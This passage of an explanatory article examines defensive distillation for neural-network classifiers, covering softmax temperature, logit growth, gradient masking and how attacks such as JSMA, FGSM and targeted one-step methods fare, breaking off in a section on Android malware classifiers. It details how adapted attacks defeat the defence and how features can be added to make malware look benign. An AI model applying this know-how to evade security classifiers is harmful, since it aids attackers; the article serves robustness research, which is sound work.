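# Which attacks defensive distillation stops, and how to choose its temperature

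## What defensive distillation is and what its authors left open

Defensive distillation is a way of training a neural-network classifier that is meant to stop small malicious changes to its input from fooling it. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed it in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. They trained one network, then trained a second on the first one's class probabilities, with a setting called the temperature well above its normal value in both rounds. On handwritten digits, the success rate of the attack they tried fell from about 96% to under 1%, and the classifier lost almost no accuracy. The method was attractive when few other countermeasures existed, because it needs no new architecture and doesn't slow down the finished classifier. But they tried only one attack, which left open which others the defence stops, and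 they gave no rule for choosing the temperature.

### Adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier correctly reads a scanned handwritten 7. An attacker lightens some pixels and darkens others so that the classifier reads a 1, though a person still sees a 7. The altered scan is an adversarial example, an input changed slightly and on purpose so that a model misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel of a photograph by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a large image network gave the photograph a different label. They attributed this weakness to the way a unit in a network multiplies each pixel by a weight and sums the results. If an attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction of its weight, hundreds or thousands of small effects add up to a large one.

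Three distances are commonly used to measure how much an image has changed. The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, the L2 distance is the Euclidean size of the change, and the L-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel. Say the scanned 7 has 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Turning 20 black pixels white gives an L0 distance of 20, an L2 distance of about 4.5 and an L-infinity distance of 1, the maximum. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an L0 distance of 784, also the maximum, but an L2 distance of only 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1. A defence might resist the 20-pixel change but not the overall shift, so a robustness figure means little without the distance used. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, add that no such distance perfectly captures what people see as similar.

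Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the model's parameters and can compute its gradients, which measure how fast each output changes as a given pixel changes. A black-box attacker sees at most the model's outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also classes adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they face, as white-box.

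A black-box attacker can often still succeed, because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others too, which researchers call transferability. The attacker can train a substitute network on similar digits, find an altered 7 that the substitute classifies as a 1, and submit it to the real model. Papernot and colleagues therefore thought it fair to assume that the attacker has access to the trained network.

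Finally, attacks differ in their goal. A targeted attack tries to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class, such as reading a 7 as a 1. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, such as a 9 or a 4. Given an input x, a targeted attack looks for the smallest change δ that makes the classifier assign x + δ to the target class, with size measured in one of the three distances. Targeted attacks are harder, and any that succeeds also counts as a successful untargeted attack. A defence that stops targeted attacks may therefore still let untargeted ones through. The 2015 tests of defensive distillation used only targeted attacks.

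### Temperature and soft labels

The last step in a classifier of this kind turns raw class scores, the logits, into probabilities. The function that does it is the softmax, and the temperature T is a number by which it first divides every logit. The probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit for class i and the sum runs over all the classes. Ordinary classifiers use T = 1. Imagine a network that knows only three digits and gives the scanned 7 a logit of 10 for "7", 6 for "1" and 2 for "4". With those logits held fixed, the probabilities at four temperatures are:

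| Temperature | "7" | "1" | "4" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 60.6% | 27.2% | 12.2% |
| 20 | 40.2% | 32.9% | 26.9% |
| 100 | 34.7% | 33.3% | 32.0% |

Changing the temperature T changes the gaps between the class probabilities but not their order, so the network's answer is "7" at every temperature. As T grows without limit, the probability of every class approaches one divided by the number of classes.

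In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted flatter probabilities to help them transfer what a large model, or a group of models, had learned to a small model that needs little compute to run. They argued that much of this learning is in the probabilities of the wrong answers. For example, a good image classifier gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of being a carrot. At T = 1, such probabilities can be one in a million or one in a billion, too small to have much influence on the training of another network. A higher temperature raises them enough to influence it.

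Class probabilities used as training targets are called soft labels, while the usual hard label names one correct class and gives the rest zero. On MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, a small network trained on hard labels made 146 test errors. When it was also trained to match a large network's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74, close to the large network's 67.

### The training procedure

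Papernot and colleagues kept most of this recipe. Their version has four steps:

1. Train a first network, the teacher, on the training images and their hard labels, with the softmax at a high temperature T, for instance 20.
2. Run the teacher over the same training images, still at temperature T, and record its class probabilities. These soft labels replace the hard ones.
3. Train a second network of exactly the same shape on the same images and the soft labels, again at temperature T. This is the distilled model.
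4. Set the temperature back to 1 and deploy the distilled model. The teacher has no further use.

The authors illustrate the effect of soft labels with a badly written 7 that looks a good deal like a 1. With a hard label, the training loss for that image is −log p₇, where p₇ is the probability the network gives to "7". The loss keeps falling as p₇ approaches 1, so training pushes the network towards total confidence despite the resemblance. If the teacher's soft label is instead 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1", the loss becomes −0.6 log p₇ − 0.4 log p₁, which is lowest when the distilled model also gives 0.6 and 0.4. The authors expected a network trained on such labels to fit individual images less tightly and to behave more smoothly in the space around them, and they thought this smoothness would make the network harder to attack.

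Papernot et al. acknowledged a gap in this reasoning. The distilled model has the same architecture as the teacher and learns to match its probabilities, so perfect training would just reproduce the teacher. They answered that real training is imperfect, because it uses finite data and finds only approximate solutions, and that in their experiments the distilled model did behave better under attack. That observation doesn't explain why the second round of training should help. They also acknowledged that the final step needed further formal analysis. High temperature makes a network's output less sensitive to its input during training, but the deployed model runs at T = 1. They believed that the lower sensitivity persists in the weights.

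Defensive distillation differs from the distillation of Hinton and colleagues mainly in purpose. Their method makes a model smaller, while defensive distillation keeps the model the same size and is meant to make it harder to fool. The original method can also use unlabelled images for the second round of training, and it worked better with some weight on the correct hard labels, whereas the defensive procedure reuses the training set and relies on the soft labels alone. Defensive distillation is also unrelated to present-day defences against distillation itself. For example, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) describes measures against outsiders who copy the abilities of its model Claude, and Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, distort a classifier's published probabilities so that a copy trained on them performs worse.

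### What the authors left open

The attack in the 2015 experiments came from a companion paper by largely the same group, *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). The attack uses gradients to rank pixels by how much they help the target class, then changes a few of them by a large amount. Other attacks of the time worked quite differently, and *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* says the defence might still be vulnerable to three of them.

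One attack uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, to search for an image that minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the squared L2 distance from the original image, multiplied by a constant c. The second is a loss that is low when the model gives the target class. The attacker repeats the search with different values of c to find the closest image that the model assigns to the target class. The attack is slow but tends to find very small changes.

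The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the image x and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

This attack needs the least computation of the three and is deliberately crude, yet with ε = 0.25 it made one undefended MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits.

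Genetic algorithms, the third possibility, need no gradients. They make random variations of an image, keep those that score best for the target class, and repeat. The work that Papernot and colleagues had in mind used this method to produce "fooling images", which look like noise to a person but which a network labels with high confidence as, say, a television. Including it on the list is slightly odd, because elsewhere in their paper Papernot and colleagues dismiss such images as irrelevant to security on the grounds that a human would notice them. The search method is a more serious concern than those images, because the defence is supposed to work by shrinking gradients, and small gradients don't directly hinder an attacker who never computes them.

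The authors thought distillation would probably help with all three, but their evidence was thin. It came from preliminary work by David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow, who had tested a related technique called label smoothing, in which every image of a 7 gets the same slightly softened label (0.9 for "7" and a small equal amount for each other digit). Label smoothing gave partial resistance to the fast gradient sign method. When Papernot and colleagues tried smoothed labels against their own attack, the attack still succeeded 86% of the time. A technique can therefore resist one attack fairly well and fail against another, which is a reason for caution about extending results from tested attacks to untested ones.

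The experiments measured distance by counting altered pixels (the L0 distance), and the authors left L2 and other measures to future work. They noted that the right measure depends on the application: someone disguising malware has to keep the program working, and a count of changed pixels doesn't measure that. They also excluded training-time attacks, known as poisoning, in which an attacker slips altered or mislabelled examples into the training data, such as 7s with a particular mark in the corner and the label "1". Defensive distillation doesn't check for such examples, and a teacher that had learned the false association could presumably pass it on through its soft labels.

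The authors left the temperature to trial and error, writing that defenders "will have to empirically find a temperature value T" that balances robustness against accuracy. They tried values from 1 to 100 and suggested 20 for their MNIST network, but gave no formula for choosing a temperature for another network or dataset. Each trial requires training two networks, which is tedious but feasible. A more serious problem is that the defender has to measure robustness with some attack, and the temperature that looks best is best only against that attack. If the attack misses adversarial examples that a better one would find, the defender may merely pick the temperature at which the attack fails. Small gradients can cause this through gradient masking, in which the gradients become useless to an attacker while the adversarial examples remain. A defender therefore needs to know which attacks the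 defence stops to choose the temperature.

Papernot and colleagues wrote that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, since even for an attacker aware of it "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack". They argued that existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any model, so knowing about the defence should not help an attacker. They also thought distillation should make the model strictly better, because it raises the model's confidence across much of the space of possible inputs.

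Neither reason is strong. Goodfellow and colleagues built the fast gradient sign method for speed and did not claim that it found the smallest possible change to an image. The pixel-ranking attack is a greedy search that can miss a solution. High confidence is no protection if the model is confidently wrong. Current practice has also moved away from this way of arguing. NIST now advises testing any proposed defence against strong adaptive attacks, because so many published defences passed weak tests and then failed stronger ones. Carlini and Wagner (2016) tested defensive distillation this way within a year. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, they worked out why the original attack failed and changed it accordingly.

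## What a high training temperature does to scores and gradients

The original attack failed because training at a high temperature makes the distilled model's logits very large. At temperature 100, they are roughly 100 times larger than usual. When the softmax goes back to T = 1, the probabilities become so extreme that the computer rounds the gradients to zero. Papernot and colleagues had also expected small gradients, but they thought a high temperature would produce them by making the network itself less sensitive to its input. Their argument starts from the derivative of the softmax.

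### The softmax Jacobian

The Jacobian of a classifier is the table of all its first derivatives. The entry for class i and pixel j measures how fast the probability pᵢ changes as the pixel xⱼ changes. To find it at temperature T, write pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / g, where g = Σₗ exp(zₗ / T), and apply the quotient rule:

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = [ g · exp(zᵢ / T) · ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − exp(zᵢ / T) · Σₗ exp(zₗ / T) · ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ ] / (T g²)

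The T in the denominator appears because differentiating exp(z / T) brings out a factor of 1/T. Replacing each exponential divided by g with a probability gives a shorter form:

∂pᵢ/∂xⱼ = (pᵢ / T) · Σₗ pₗ (∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ − ∂zₗ/∂xⱼ)

So a pixel affects the probability of class i only if it moves that class's logit differently from the others. Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every entry of the Jacobian. They gave two reasons: each entry has a factor of 1/T, and the softmax divides the logits by T before exponentiating them.

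The second reason doesn't always support the paper's argument. Dividing by T flattens the probabilities, which makes a very confident network more sensitive. Take the scanned 7 with logits of 10, 6 and 2, and a pixel that raises only the logit for "7", by one unit for each unit of brightness. The entry for "7" is then p₇(1 − p₇) / T, which is 0.018 at T = 1, 0.048 at T = 5, 0.012 at T = 20 and 0.002 at T = 100. Sensitivity rises at first and falls below its starting value only at higher temperatures. This is a small flaw, since the paper recommends high temperatures anyway.

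The return to T = 1 after training is a bigger problem. "Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" predicts that the low sensitivity will survive because resetting the temperature doesn't change the weights. But the reduction it derives comes from the softmax, and setting T back to 1 removes the factor 1/T and undoes the flattening. The weights determine the logits z and their derivatives ∂z/∂x, which the derivation takes as given. Sensitivity would stay low only if training at a high temperature produced logits that respond less to the input, and a calculation with fixed logits can't show that it does.

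### How training cancels the temperature

In practice, the logits grow when a network is trained at a higher temperature. Training lowers the loss by pushing the probability of the correct class towards 1, which requires large differences between the values z / T that enter the exponentials. At T = 100, the logits must be 100 times larger than at T = 1 to give the same probabilities. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by 100 is enough to produce them. The teacher learns large logits from the hard labels, and the distilled model ends up with logits on a similar scale because it learns to match the teacher's probabilities at the same temperature.

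Carlini and Wagner checked this on MNIST at T = 100 by adding up the absolute values of the ten logits for each image (the L1 norm). The mean was 5.8 for a network trained without distillation and 482 for the distilled one, about 83 times as large. The totals varied widely between images in both networks, with standard deviations of 6.4 and 457. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) gives the same explanation, that logits grow in proportion to the training temperature.

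Some figures in the original paper don't fit this as well. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, Papernot and colleagues reported that the highest class probability averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40. If the logits had grown in full proportion to T, the average would have stayed near 0.72. The figures would make sense if they came from a single trained network evaluated at three temperatures, but the authors don't specify how they obtained them.

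Another of their measurements also suggests larger logits. They averaged the confidence of distilled CIFAR-10 models on the test images, counting each misclassified image as zero. The average rose from 71.85% at a training temperature of 1 to 81.06% at 20. The model trained at 20 classified only 81.39% of the images correctly, so its confidence on the correctly classified images must have averaged more than 99%. That requires larger logits than at T = 1, though not necessarily 20 times larger.

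### Why the gradient becomes exactly zero

Suppose an ordinary network gives an image the logits 4, 1 and 0, with the correct class first. A network trained at T = 100 that has stretched its logits in full gives 400, 100 and 0. The two agree during training but not after deployment:

| Network | Logits | Temperature | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
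| Distilled, in training | 400, 100, 0 | 100 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Distilled, deployed | 400, 100, 0 | 1 | almost 1, 5 × 10⁻¹³¹, 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ |

Neural networks usually run on 32-bit floating-point numbers, and the smallest positive number in that format is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. Both wrong classes therefore get a probability of exactly 0, and the correct class gets exactly 1. Carlini and Wagner found that the wrong-class probabilities of their distilled network rounded to 0 in most cases.

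The effect on an attacker follows from the gradient of the training loss, which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write out for an image x with correct class y:

∇ₓJ = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

When p_y is exactly 1 and every other probability is exactly 0, each term is zero, however strongly the logits respond to the pixels. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each derivative, so in exact arithmetic a gradient of 10⁻¹³⁰ would work as well as a gradient of 0.1. But when every derivative is zero, its sign is also zero, and the method returns the image unchanged.

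Carlini and Wagner's adapted attack divides the stretched logits by 100 before the softmax, which restores the probabilities in the first row of the table. The gradient becomes −0.064 ∇z₁ + 0.047 ∇z₂ + 0.017 ∇z₃, which the attacker can use to lower the score of the correct class and raise the others.

This can happen even with images that aren't easy to classify. A wrong class's probability rounds to exactly zero once its logit is about 104 below the highest, or about 87 below on hardware that treats the very smallest numbers as zero. If training at T = 100 makes the logits the full 100 times larger, a gap of just over 1 in the ordinary network is enough. With only two classes, that gap corresponds to a confidence of about 74%.

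### Why scale alone adds no robustness

Multiplying all logits by a positive constant α changes no prediction, and the proof takes two lines:

1. For any image x, zᵢ(x) > zₖ(x) exactly when α zᵢ(x) > α zₖ(x), so the class with the highest logit stays the same.
2. An altered image x + δ therefore fools the scaled network exactly when it fools the original, and the smallest δ that does so is the same in every distance.

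Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, build an attack around this fact. Close to an image, they treat the logits as linear functions of the pixels. The distance from the image to the boundary between its class y and another class i is then approximately

|z_y − zᵢ| / ‖∇z_y − ∇zᵢ‖

For an L2 distance, the denominator is the ordinary length of the gradient difference. For an L-infinity distance, it is the sum of the absolute values. If the gap between the logits is 3 and the denominator is 1.5, the boundary is 2 units away. Multiplying the logits by 100 scales both numbers, giving 300 divided by 150, which is still 2. Papernot and colleagues based their argument only on how steeply the probabilities change, which doesn't by itself determine how far away the boundary is.

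Scaling the logits doesn't make the classifier smoother everywhere, either. With two classes, the slope of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the gap between the logits. Far from the boundary, p(1 − p) is so close to zero that the probability surface is nearly flat. At the boundary, p is 0.5, so multiplying the logits by 100 makes the probability change 100 times faster. An attacker who starts on the flat part can't tell from the slope which way the boundary lies, but the boundary is no further away than before.

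Switching the softmax from T = 100 to T = 1 has the same effect as multiplying the logits by 100. Defensive distillation ends with this switch, which therefore can't add robustness. Any real gain requires training at a high temperature to change more than the scale of the logits.

A high training temperature might move the decision boundaries further from the images. The temperature affects how much information about the wrong classes reaches the distilled model. It also changes the training steps, because the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit contains a factor of 1/T. With the same learning rate, a network trained at T = 100 starts with much smaller updates and may settle on different boundaries. But the Jacobian argument doesn't imply that these boundaries would be further away, so experiments that vary the temperature are needed to find out.

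### The measured gradients

Papernot and colleagues did measure the gradients of their CIFAR-10 models. For each of the 10,000 test images they computed the average size of the derivatives that an attacker would use, and then counted images by size:

| Average gradient | Without distillation | Distilled at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001 | 4,763 images | 172 images |
| Below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 images | 7,908 images |

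They described this as a reduction by factors larger than 10³⁰ and took it as evidence that distillation had made the model smoother around the images. They reasoned that an attacker would find it harder to work out which pixels mattered and would have to change more of them.

The gradients in the table were computed in 32-bit precision, which stores numbers at full precision only down to about 10⁻³⁸. Smaller numbers lose digits, and below about 10⁻⁴⁵ they become zero. A gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ is therefore either zero or close to the smallest number the format can hold. Roughly four images in five had gradients this small, which shows that the gradients had nearly vanished in the computer's arithmetic, but not that the nearest adversarial examples were any farther away.

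Rescaling the logits can shrink gradients by a factor of 10³⁰ without any smoothing. If a two-class network has a gap of 0.75 between its logits, multiplying its logits by 100 widens the gap to 75. The derivative of the class probability then falls by a factor of about 10³⁰, although the decision boundary doesn't move. Rescaling could also explain the 172 images that kept large gradients, if they lie near a boundary, where a rescaled network is steep. The counts are therefore consistent with rescaling alone, but they can't rule out some real smoothing as well, because rescaling this large would hide it.

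### Gradient masking

The vanished gradients are a case of gradient masking, a term Papernot and several co-authors introduced in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016). The paper describes distillation as making a model robust to infinitesimal changes. That is accurate for the probabilities, which hardly move when a pixel changes by a tiny amount. But an attacker wants to change the predicted class, and can use larger changes that are still small.

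The inventors of defensive distillation later accepted that it had masked gradients. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) wrote that the original method destroyed the gradients that some attacks rely on instead of reducing the model's errors. They also referred to its "numerical instabilities".

A good test for gradient masking is to restore the gradients without changing any of the defended model's predictions. If an attack then succeeds, its earlier failure was not evidence of robustness. Brendel and Bethge (2017) ran such a test in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, on a different defence that trains a network's units to stay at the flat ends of their range. In their version of the defended network, more than 98% of the gradient elements were exactly zero. The whole gradient was zero for 97.9% of the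 images, so the fast gradient sign method left those images unchanged.

The network appeared to keep 96.6% accuracy under that attack. Brendel and Bethge then computed gradients from a copy with less steep units and tried the resulting images on the original network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. In a second network, built from a different type of unit, the saturation was in the softmax. When they scaled down the softmax's inputs, much as one would divide a distilled model's logits by T, accuracy fell from 98.0% to 8.4%. They also varied the steepness of the units gradually, and the attack succeeded less often as more gradients became zero, which is stronger evidence than a single before-and-after comparison.

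Croce and Hein found a similar pattern in a CIFAR-10 network trained with an unusual loss function. Its robust accuracy was 90.2% against a standard attack that follows the gradient of the loss over many small steps. Dividing the logits by a million reduced this to 12.9%, and to 2.5% with a larger step size. Their own attack, which gives the same result whatever the scale of the logits, reduced it to 0.3% without the division.

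Masking and real robustness can also occur together. Croce and Hein tested another CIFAR-10 network whose gradients were almost all zero, and attacks on the usual loss left it with a robust accuracy of 78.94%. Their combination of four stronger attacks lowered this to 40.22%, so masking had roughly doubled the apparent robustness, but a good deal of robustness remained. Proof that defensive distillation masks gradients therefore doesn't rule out that it also provides some real robustness.

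### The argument from learning theory

Papernot and colleagues had a second argument, which doesn't depend on the Jacobian. It uses a theorem by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about when a learning rule generalises, meaning that its average loss on new data approaches the best achievable. The theorem has two conditions. As the number n of training examples grows, the rule's loss on the training data must approach the minimum. The rule must also be stable, so that replacing one training example hardly changes the result. Formally, if S and S′ are training sets that differ in one item, and A(S) is the model that the rule produces from S, then for every possible example z

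|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ ε(n)

where ℓ is the loss and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

The authors claimed that defensive distillation meets both conditions. They said that with a suitable temperature, teachers trained on S and S′ produce nearly the same soft labels, which makes the procedure stable. Since training also minimises the loss on the training data, they concluded that the distilled model generalises well.

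The stability step is weak. If the logits stay fixed while T rises, all soft labels approach the same uniform probabilities, so two teachers will agree, but only because their labels no longer contain any information. If the logits grow along with T, the labels don't flatten, and a high temperature gives no reason to expect closer agreement. There may be a useful range in between, but the paper neither derives one nor measures how much the labels change when one training image changes. The definition also requires similar distilled models, which similar labels don't guarantee, because small differences in the data can lead the training of a neural network to different solutions.

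We could conclude little about attacks even from a sound proof of generalisation. The theorem concerns average loss on new examples from the same source as the training data, but an attacker picks inputs because the model gets them wrong. The undefended MNIST network in the same paper classified 99.51% of images correctly, yet the attack nearly always succeeded against it. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged there that adversarial examples need not come from the distribution the network is trained to learn, and that they are not a traditional overfitting problem.

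They acknowledged that they had not strictly proved that a distilled model generalises better than one trained without distillation. They explained that such a proof is difficult because training a deep network is a non-convex problem, in which the optimiser may not find the best solution, and because they knew of no good results on whether such networks are learnable. They offered the argument as an intuition for why distillation may help, and as a first step for others to build on.

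## The attacks defensive distillation was shown to stop

Most of the early evidence for defensive distillation comes from tests with two attacks, the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). JSMA is the pixel-ranking attack used in the original experiments. Both attacks rely on the model's gradients, and both nearly always failed on handwritten digits when the training temperature was high enough.

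### How JSMA chooses pixels

JSMA takes an image and a target class t, and looks for the two pixels that would help the target most. For each pair of pixels p and q, it computes two sums from the Jacobian:

α = Σ_{i∈{p,q}} ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ

β = Σ_{i∈{p,q}} Σ_{j≠t} ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ

Here Fⱼ is the network's output for class j. The first sum estimates how much brightening both pixels would raise the output for the target class, and the second estimates the change in the combined output for all other classes. The attack considers only pairs with α > 0 and β < 0, and picks the pair with the largest value of −αβ. It sets both pixels to full brightness, where they stay, then recomputes the Jacobian and searches again. It stops when the network classifies the image as the target class or the attack has changed the maximum number of pixels.

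The attack searches for pairs of pixels because few single pixels meet both conditions. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, brightening one pixel raises the target's output at a rate of 5 but also raises the other outputs at 0.1, so that pixel fails the second condition. Another pixel has rates of −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Their rates sum to α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair meets both conditions.

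The attack succeeded in 97.1% of 270,000 attempts against an undefended MNIST network, and the successful attempts changed an average of 32 of the 784 pixels. In an online study, 349 participants read original and altered digits. They read 95.3% of the unaltered digits correctly, and about 90% of those with up to 112 changed pixels. Accuracy fell to 71% when more pixels were changed, so the later experiments limited the attack to changing 112 pixels.

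Whether the attack uses the derivatives of the logits or of the probabilities matters a great deal for the defence. The original attack used those of the logits, because those of the probabilities were extreme and gave less accurate results. But the group told Carlini and Wagner in a personal communication that they used the probabilities when they attacked distilled networks. The derivative of a probability contains that probability as a factor, so if the target's probability rounds to zero, α is zero for every pair, no pair qualifies, and the attack can stop before changing any pixels.

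An attack on the logits wouldn't have this problem. If distillation only multiplied every logit by 100, the scores −αβ of all pairs would grow in proportion, so the attack would pick the same pixels. This attack does give too much weight to classes that have no chance of being predicted. Uniform scaling doesn't make that weakness worse, although Carlini and Wagner argue that larger logits do.

### The 2015 experiment

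Papernot and colleagues used nine-layer networks with four convolutional layers, two pooling layers, two fully connected layers and a final softmax layer. They trained one on MNIST and a wider one on CIFAR-10, each with and without distillation at T = 20. They drew 100 random test images from each dataset and tried to make the network misclassify every image as each of the nine other classes, for 900 attempts per network.

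JSMA could change at most 112 features. A feature is a single number in the input, so an MNIST pixel is one feature and a CIFAR-10 pixel, with its three colour values, is three. The attack set each feature it changed to a fixed high value, which was 1 on MNIST and 2 on CIFAR-10, where preprocessed values ranged from −2.22 to 2.62.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate without distillation | 95.89% | 89.9% |
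| Attack success rate with distillation | 1.34% | 16.76% |
| Accuracy without distillation | 99.51% | 80.95% |
| Accuracy with distillation | 99.05% | 81.39% |

On MNIST, only about 12 of the 900 attempts succeeded against the distilled network. Distillation lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on MNIST and raised it slightly on CIFAR-10. Higher temperatures further reduced the attack's success rate on both datasets. Elsewhere, the paper gives CIFAR-10 success rates of 87.89% and 18.23% for the same two settings, an unexplained discrepancy that is small compared with the effect of distillation.

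The limit of 112 features is less justified on CIFAR-10, because the participants in the perception study saw only digits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so the attack could change less than 4% of them, compared with 14% on MNIST. The attack still fooled the undefended network in about nine out of ten attempts.

"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" also estimates how many features an attacker must change to get any wrong answer. For each of the 10,000 test images, it takes the smallest change the attack found across the nine target classes, then averages these. Distillation raised the average on MNIST from 1.55% of the pixels to 13.79%, or from about 12 pixels to 108. On CIFAR-10, distillation at T = 50 raised it from 0.39% of the features to 2.56%. The paper calls this average the network's robustness, but a greedy search only gives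 an upper limit on the smallest change that would work. The MNIST figure after distillation is also close to the 112 pixels at which the attack gives up, so it probably reflects failed searches more than adversarial examples that require large changes.

### Smoothed labels instead of a teacher

Softening the labels without a teacher did not stop JSMA, which succeeded 86% of the time against the network that Papernot and colleagues trained on smoothed labels and about 1% of the time against the distilled one. They attributed the difference to the teacher's probabilities, which contain information about which digits look alike that smoothed labels leave out. Since label smoothing had partly resisted FGSM, they suggested that it might stop simple attacks that need little computation but not more powerful iterative ones.

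However, this comparison changes two things, because the smoothed-label network had neither a teacher nor a raised temperature. Training on targets of 0.9 for the correct digit and 0.01 for each of the others pushes the correct logit about 4.5 above the others (the natural logarithm of 90) and no further. The wrong classes then keep probabilities of around 0.01, which are far too large to round to zero. JSMA therefore had usable gradients, and this alone could account for the 86%.

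Katzir and Elovici separated the effect of the temperature from that of the soft labels in *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*. They trained a single network at a high temperature, without a teacher or soft labels, and then set the temperature back to 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this network was about as accurate and as resistant to attacks as one trained with the full two-stage procedure. The protection against JSMA therefore seems to come mostly from the temperature, and is unlikely to come from knowledge of which classes look alike.

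### FGSM and the 2016 follow-up

FGSM moves every pixel by ε in a single step, which can be enough to change the model's prediction because the small effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that if a unit has n inputs whose weights have an average size of m, such a step can change the unit's weighted sum by up to ε · m · n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.05 and ε = 0.3, that is almost 12. The effects of random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

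For a linear two-class model, no change within the same L-infinity distance does more damage than this step. For a deep network, the step only approximates the most damaging change, and it works as long as the loss is roughly linear around the image. A step of this size is visible on an MNIST digit, but people can still read the digit because nearly every pixel is either ink or blank paper.

Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, tested FGSM on the nine-layer MNIST network, making one altered image from each of the 10,000 test images. With ε = 0.3, the attack succeeded 88.03% of the time without distillation and less than 1.5% of the time with distillation at T = 100. The attack may have caused few of these remaining errors, since a distilled MNIST network misclassifies around 1% of unaltered digits. They reported no results for CIFAR-10.

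A success rate this low can mean that the attack left the images unchanged. In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) inspected the attacked images for networks distilled at T = 50 on three datasets: MNIST, house numbers photographed from the street (SVHN), and letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). On MNIST and notMNIST, the gradients had vanished and the attacked images were usually identical to the originals, in which case the test measures ordinary accuracy.

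Ross and Doshi-Velez then used a targeted version of the same one-step attack. Instead of raising the loss for the correct class, it lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t))

The gradients no longer vanished, and the distilled networks were as vulnerable as undistilled ones. This attack is hardly more sophisticated than FGSM, and it wasn't designed with distillation in mind.

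Katzir and Elovici explain the difference with the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is pᵢ − yᵢ, where pᵢ is the network's probability for class i and yᵢ is 1 for the class used as the label and 0 for the rest. Once a distilled network's probabilities have rounded to 1 and 0, every derivative is zero if the label is the correct class. If the label is the attacker's target class instead, the derivative is 0 − 1 = −1 for the target and 1 − 0 = 1 for the correct class, so the attacker has a strong gradient for raising the target's logit and lowering the correct class's. JSMA is also targeted, but it doesn't benefit because it uses the derivatives of the probabilities instead of the loss.

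Katzir and Elovici tested defensive distillation on a two-class version of MNIST at T = 30. FGSM, an iterated form of FGSM and JSMA all failed against the distilled network, but the targeted one-step attack and its iterated form succeeded. They concluded that defensive distillation is highly effective against untargeted attacks and unsuitable against targeted ones. The first claim is too strong, because an attacker who would accept any wrong answer can pick a target and run the targeted attack.

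Papernot and his co-authors did not adapt JSMA or FGSM to the defence. Their results are good evidence that someone who runs these two attacks unmodified will usually fail against a distilled digit classifier. They are little evidence of how the defence would hold up against an attacker who investigates why the attack failed, and a defender can't rule out such an attacker.

### Malware and text

Malware is a harder test in one respect, because the attacker has to keep the program working. Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, used 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They described each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera.

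The attack is a version of JSMA adapted to this kind of data. At each step, it adds the feature that pushes the classifier most towards "benign". It can't remove features, since that might break the app, and it can add at most 20, all from the file where an app declares its components and permissions. Malicious apps in the collection have 62 features on average.

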